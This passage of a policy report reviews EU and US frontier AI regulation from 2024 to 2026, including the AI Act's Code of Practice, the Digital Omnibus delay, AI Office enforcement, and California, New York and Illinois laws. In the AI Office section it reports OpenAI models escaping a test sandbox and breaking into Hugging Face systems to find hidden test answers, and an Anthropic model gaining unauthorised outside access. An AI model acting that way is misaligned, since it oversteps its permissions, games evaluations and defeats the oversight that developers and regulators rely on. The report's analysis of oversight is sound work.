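A related law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, survived. Adopted in October 2024, it treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help the person with the wrong credit score.

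The Commission listed the liability proposal for withdrawal on the same day that Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, but the timing is evidence against a connection. The Commission drafts its work programme over weeks and could hardly have rewritten it between his morning speech and the programme's adoption later that day.

The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason, and the proposal's history supports this. Almost two and a half years after the Commission had proposed the directive, neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted a position. Both had set it aside while they negotiated the AI Act. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was preparing the opinion of the Parliament's consumer protection committee, called the directive premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the work in the legal affairs committee,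 still wanted it and accused the Commission of siding with big technology companies. American pressure before the speech may have made the Commission readier to give up, but the proposal had stalled so badly that little pressure was needed.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. The Omnibus that it proposed the following month contained no rules on civil liability.

### What the Code of Practice requires

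Article 55 does not specify how much testing or cybersecurity is enough. The Act leaves these details to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this in some other way.

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code. Bengio chaired the group responsible for technical measures to reduce risk, and helped turn the EU's general duties into practical ones. The code came out on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

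The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a framework defining how much of each risk it will accept. For every model, the company has to consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with the levels in its framework, leaving a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, normally by the time of release. The report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail.

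This is close to a safety case, and the EU had nothing so specific in January 2025. But the company chooses its own risk levels, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives companies two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death.

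The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and changed the safety chapter considerably before the final version. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final code has ten, partly because the experts merged some. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The third draft also named a security standard that the research institute RAND designed to stop organised criminals and insiders. The final code doesn't name the standard, but asks companies to set a security goal that covers such attackers. Neither version required protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services, though the scientists had wanted governments to be ready to demand it.

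OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifled innovation. The Act still applied to Meta, and the European Commission had warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information. Shortly before enforcement began, the Commission wrote that most of the relevant developers had signed and were implementing the code.

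### From "no pause" to a proposed delay

On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause. Mistral still signed the code a few weeks later.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also opposed a delay at first. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that she stressed the need to have technical standards ready and national authorities in place. They were not ready, and on November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules. It did not propose delaying the duties for models with systemic risk, so Regnier's answer still held for frontier models.

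The Commission originally wanted a flexible start date for the high-risk rules. They would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can now plan more easily, but they will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

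Negotiators reached agreement on May 7, 2026. The Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law took effect on July 27, six days before the stand-alone high-risk rules would have started.

### The dates before and after

The table compares the original AI Act with the version amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

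| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | The same; new bans from December 2, 2026 | Adds bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | February 2, 2025 | The same | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
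| Duties for all general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | The same | None |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | The same | None |
| Both sets of model duties, for models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | The same | None |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | The same | None |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | The same for new systems; December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market | None |
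| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Simpler paperwork for more companies |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery moved to its own law |

Stand-alone high-risk systems therefore got 16 extra months and product-embedded ones 12. Some systems will be exempt for much longer. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other companies for years without meeting the rules. This exemption was in the original Act, but the delay gives companies more time to qualify for it. How long it lasts will vary, because developers tend to update software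 often and a significant design change ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also narrowed the rules for products. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where other EU laws protect people at least as well as the Act, so that companies do not have to meet the same requirement twice. For machinery, it must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. How much protection these changes remove depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

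Negotiators did not accept all of the Commission's proposals. The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff about AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training, but the final law keeps a weaker duty on companies. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring developers to register systems in an Annex III category that they consider not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the registration requirement and only shortens the form. Without registration, a developer could exempt its own system without anyone outside the company knowing.

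The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. Besides the new bans, it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When the AI Office investigates these systems, it can enter company premises in the EU, question staff, seal records and impose daily penalties for failure to cooperate.

### Did the frontier duties really survive?

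The final text of the simplification law does not change the articles that define models with systemic risk, require developers to notify the Commission about them and set out the four duties. It also keeps the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate a model and restrict or recall it, along with the fines for developers. The law mentions Articles 51 and 52 only in a list of powers that the Commission already had, including the power to change the compute threshold. It repeats this list to add two new powers.

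Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, also concluded that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also made a small change to the rules on codes of practice. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could approve a code in a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Omnibus removed this option, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The change makes little difference to signatories, who can still rely on an adequate code. But it removes one possible way to extend the code's authority to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, although it was never clear how far "general validity" would have bound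 them.

The Act's protection for whistleblowers also began on August 2, 2026, as planned.

### Were missing standards a good reason for the delay?

The Commission's case depends on how the EU regulates products. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies then write technical standards that spell out what those requirements mean. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to work out what the law requires and may get it wrong.

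The standards bodies were supposed to finish their standards in April 2025 and missed the deadline by a wide margin. Many national governments were also late to appoint authorities to supervise the rules and to approve the organisations that check products. The preamble to the Omnibus cites both failures as the reason for delaying the rules and describes the resulting burden on companies as "heavier than expected".

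Critics of the Omnibus reply that the law never required companies to use the standards, and that it allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards were late. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. On this view, public bodies failed to do their work on time, and job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for protection as a result. More than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in their joint opinion of January 20, 2026, but were concerned about the delay when AI was developing so quickly.

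The Commission's reason justifies a short delay. A maker of medical devices cannot get an outside assessment if no organisation is approved to do one, and a small company would have found it expensive to interpret the Act alone and then redo the work when the standards came out. The case for fixed dates is weaker, because the Commission's own proposal would have ended the delay soon after the standards were ready. Missing standards also do not explain changes such as the narrower definition of a safety component, which will still apply once the standards exist.

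The EU also had no finished standards for frontier models in August 2025, so it used the Code of Practice in their place and kept to its original date. That was easier with a few dozen developers than with the thousands of companies that make or use high-risk systems, but it shows that the EU could start enforcing rules with a temporary substitute when it wanted to.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

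The duties for frontier models were binding in their first year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The AI Office collected information and held what it called "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It planned to continue these after August 2, 2026, and to use its formal powers when the dialogues were not enough. The Commission can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's global annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7 percent figure in many accounts of the Act applies to banned practices.

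The Commission's rules of procedure took effect on August 10, eight days after the powers they govern. The regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects outside experts and how it conducts proceedings that could end in a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies can face fines for ignoring such a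 request or giving a misleading answer.

The office had two urgent incidents to ask about that summer. In July, The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, while searching for the hidden answers to their test. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies by July 31.

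Regnier raised the pressure on September 11, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointing out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the AI Act "fully enforced". That was true of the rules for frontier models, but the EU had postponed the high-risk rules less than two months earlier.

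Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) said that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she confirmed that the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. On October 9, the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI systems, both of which the scientists had covered in their red lines.

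By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine, compulsory evaluation or recall of a frontier model. This is not surprising after four months, since such proceedings take time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The AI Office's size may limit what it can do. It had more than 140 employees in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but does not set a number.

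The investigation also raises a legal problem that more staff would not solve. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the incidents, which happened during tests. The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use, and that the exemption is a poor fit for any model that was already on sale when it escaped. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers over a frontier model begin only at release, while the scientists had wanted outside oversight from the start of development.

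## Did federal attempts to block US state AI laws succeed?

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, so after Trump revoked Biden's order, binding rules for frontier developers could come only from the states. Republicans in Washington twice tried to preempt such rules, meaning to override state law with federal law. In mid-2025 they tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and that December Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state laws. Neither attempt had removed a state law on frontier models by December 2026. State governors and legislators cut far more out of these laws than Washington did, and they began before Trump returned to office.

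### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

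The bill was closer to the scientists' plan than anything then in force in the United States, and Bengio publicly supported it. It was also stricter than the EU's rules. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

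The EU deals with this problem by letting the Commission add smaller models to its list, while Newsom's veto left models of every size uncovered. A year later, he signed a bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations but much lighter duties, which suggests the threshold was not the main obstacle.

The veto influenced later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, none of which required developers to be able to shut a model down. Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and Wiener waited for their report before writing the main part of a new bill.

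### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted some laws, such as those that made AI easier to deploy. The moratorium set no federal safety rules to replace the state and local laws.

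The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, without a separate vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she would oppose the final version if it still included the moratorium.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd Rule it may not contain provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States that wanted additional money from BEAD, the federal programme for extending broadband, would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

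The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. The Markup, a technology news site, said the condition applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records the argument of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that the wording put all $42 billion of the programme at risk. If Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to refuse the condition.

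Supporters of the pause wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in each state. TechNet, a technology trade association, also argued that a pause would help Congress write a national framework with the industry.

The opposition was unusually broad. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the Teamsters union, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Republican opponents raised concerns about deepfakes, job losses and states' rights.

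Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for children's safety online, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and the use of people's images and likenesses. States still could not have passed laws that burdened the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expected a lot of litigation over what that meant. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise within 24 hours. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, by Andrews, quotes her explanation on the Senate floor: "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She added that the states had passed such laws.

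Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove the clause once the deal had collapsed. A handful of Republicans had defeated it by joining a united Democratic party in a closely divided Senate. The rest of the budget bill then passed 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

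Extreme risks from frontier models played little part in this debate, and no state yet had a law on them. But if Trump had signed the House's version of the bill on July 4, no state could have enforced such a law until the middle of 2035.

### California's experts and SB 53

Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, two weeks before the Senate vote. The group favoured transparency, outside testing of models and protection for whistleblowers.

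California's Senate Bill 53 has a documented link to the scientists' plan. Dawn Song, who co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", also co-wrote the California report, and Bengio reviewed a draft of it. The legislature then wrote in the text of the bill that the working group had "recommended sound principles". This link is clearer than any between the scientists and Executive Order 14110, but it does not prove that they determined the bill's content. Reviewing a draft is not the same as endorsing it, and the California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's sponsors.

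Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

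A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

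The company chooses its own thresholds, as under the Seoul pledge, but the law requires it to follow the framework it has published. It can still weaken a promise to pause, but if it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. This is one of the few duties in American law that can apply to a model before its release. The summaries cover risks the company has already assessed, but not training runs it is planning.

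The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has to report serious incidents, but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

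### Which incidents count?

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model without triggering the duty to report. A company that had signed the EU's code of practice would have to report such a theft under the code within five days.

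The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models shows how California's incident-reporting rule might work. Nobody is known to have died, and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even then, behaviour during a test designed to provoke such deception would not count. The scientists had wanted incident reports so that regulators could learn about problems early, and a report of a near miss like this one would help them do that.

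The public cannot yet judge how well the reporting works, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which would have been much closer to the power to halt deployment that the scientists had recommended. Earlier versions would also have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

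Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53, including its thresholds for compute and revenue. The final act does not ban risky releases, require audits or protect whistleblowers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

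New York kept or added some stricter rules, described in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it happened. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication without new legislation. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners.

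The new office may be the most important difference between the two states' laws. In California, reports go to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, while in New York they go to a regulator that already supervises banks and insurers. The office's effectiveness will depend largely on whether it can hire people who understand frontier models.

The table sets the two laws beside the scientists' recommendations.

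| Recommendation | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | What is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of frontier systems | Public report on each new model | The same, and a statement of company ownership | No notice of training runs |
| If-then commitments open to independent scrutiny | Published safety framework that the company must follow | The same | The company sets its own thresholds |
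| Auditor access from the start of development | Company reveals whether it used outside evaluators | The same | No outside audit required |
| Safety cases, burden of proof on developers | Public summary of the company's own risk assessments | The same | No state approval before release |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Few near misses count |
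| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | None | Other staff have only general protections |
| Security against state-level hackers | Company describes how it protects unreleased weights | The same | No required standard |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Fines paid to the state | The same | No new right to compensation |
| Readiness to halt development and deployment | None | None | No matching power |

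California's whistleblower rules strongly protect the people they cover. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but may have less protection when warning about a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

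The missing audits are a more serious weakness. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York legislators also dropped one from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Without audits, the state learns about a model mainly from the company that wants to sell it. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, but an attorney general would need another source of information to detect them.

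Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what the largest companies already claimed to do. Those requirements are still worth having in law because several companies were changing their voluntary promises at the time.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and accuses states of forcing ideological bias into models and regulating companies outside their borders.

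A president cannot repeal a state law. The Constitution, federal statutes and regulations authorised by Congress override state laws that conflict with them, but an executive order is only an instruction to the government's own staff. SB 53 therefore remained just as enforceable after Trump's order. He could only tell federal agencies to use their existing powers, and the order mostly relies on lawsuits, funding and regulation.

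The order told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set it up on January 9, 2026. To get a law struck down, the task force has to sue and persuade a judge, as JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

The federal government could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between the states. This looks hard to win against SB 53, which treats Californian and outside companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork sales even though most of the farmers affected were in other states. The government could also argue that existing federal regulations override the state laws, but there were hardly any on frontier models, partly because Trump had revoked Biden's order. A free speech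 challenge may be more dangerous to the state laws, because most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act involve publishing or reporting something, and Trump's order on state AI laws singles out those that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment.

**Funding.** The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws would lose access to BEAD broadband money not needed for building networks. Other agencies had to consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. This revived the method the Senate had rejected five months earlier. National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* (2025) explains that, under the Constitution, a condition must be related to the grant's purpose, and the government may not threaten to take away so much money that a state has no real choice. A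 broadband programme is only loosely related to tests for biological weapons.

The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could override the core of SB 53, but it is doubtful that the commission has the authority to set one. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful answers.

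The order describes these measures as a stopgap. It directs White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except in areas such as child safety and the states' own use of AI. The named exceptions do not include frontier AI safety.

### The Colorado case

The administration first went to court over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which had little to do with frontier models. The act required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. It was the only state law that Trump criticised by name in his order. xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later.

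Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the Justice Department argued Colorado's act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling discrimination based on race and sex. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that this appears to have been the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

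No judge decided whether the department was right. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

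This is the closest the federal campaign has come to a success, but it is unclear how much the campaign contributed. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once and were working on further changes before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on them, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason.

The FTC missed its March deadline. On July 1 it asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override an act like Colorado's, seven weeks after Governor Polis signed a law replacing that act. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would ever lead to a court ruling.

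### What states enacted after the order

If Trump's order was meant to discourage new frontier laws, it failed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The March amendments made the act much weaker, but they aligned it with California's law rather than with any White House proposal.

Illinois went further than California or New York. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo an outside audit every year, a requirement the other two states had dropped. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on those of California and New York. *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (PYMNTS, 2026) probably overstates the law in reporting that companies would have to prove their systems safe before release, since a yearly audit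 is not a licence and CSIS groups the law with the other light-touch ones. Still, no other American law has come as close to the independent scrutiny the scientists wanted.

California then began to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. The laws set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because they would create a separate Californian regime while international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. SB 53 still does not require an audit, so California does not yet oblige frontier developers to be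 audited.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing advanced systems that spread the means to make bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Such a court order would go far beyond any state statute, and for that reason alone it seems unlikely.

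### One national rule or none?

There is a good case for a single national rule. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, are matters of national security. State laws also differ for no obvious reason. A company that discovers an incident on a Monday may have until Thursday to report it in New York and more than a week longer in California. If twenty states each set their own deadlines, definitions and audit rules, paperwork would use up money that companies could have spent on safety. A large state can also end up setting policy for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators.

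The weakness of the moratorium and the executive order was that no national rule existed to replace the state laws. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, told The Markup that states had to keep their flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard". Supporters of the moratorium answered that a pause would give Congress time to write one. But a pause might just as easily have removed the reason to write one. Companies that face several state laws have a strong interest in a federal law, and ten years without state laws would have weakened that interest.

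The argument about start-ups is also weak against frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument fits Colorado's original act much better, because that law covered businesses that merely used AI to make decisions about people.

The states also haven't made a national rule harder to write. They mostly copied one another, so Congress could adopt much of the three states' approach with little new drafting. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for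 a technology that changes so quickly.

Congress had not blocked state AI laws by late 2026, though several bills were pending. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

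## How far did the US government return to overseeing frontier AI in 2026?

While Congress argued over the states' laws, the Trump administration began to oversee frontier models without a new statute. By December 2026 it had a programme for seeing new models early, had forced one company to withdraw two models, and had safety pledges from six companies.

### The effect of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that, according to the company, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Only selected partners received it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found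 Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

Officials reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to the legal website Just Security. Scientists had already made cyberattacks by AI one of their red lines in 2024. Anthropic had now demonstrated the risk, which placed it among the "demonstrable risks" that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on.

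On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements with CAISI, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for AI testing. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 assessments. Meta was the most important American developer without an agreement.

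The administration was also considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could make this review compulsory. They argued that the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require reporting, gives no clear power to make a company hand over the model itself. They instead proposed a voluntary test of two or three weeks at CAISI. If CAISI found a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could use an existing emergency fund to help exposed organisations prepare.

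### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

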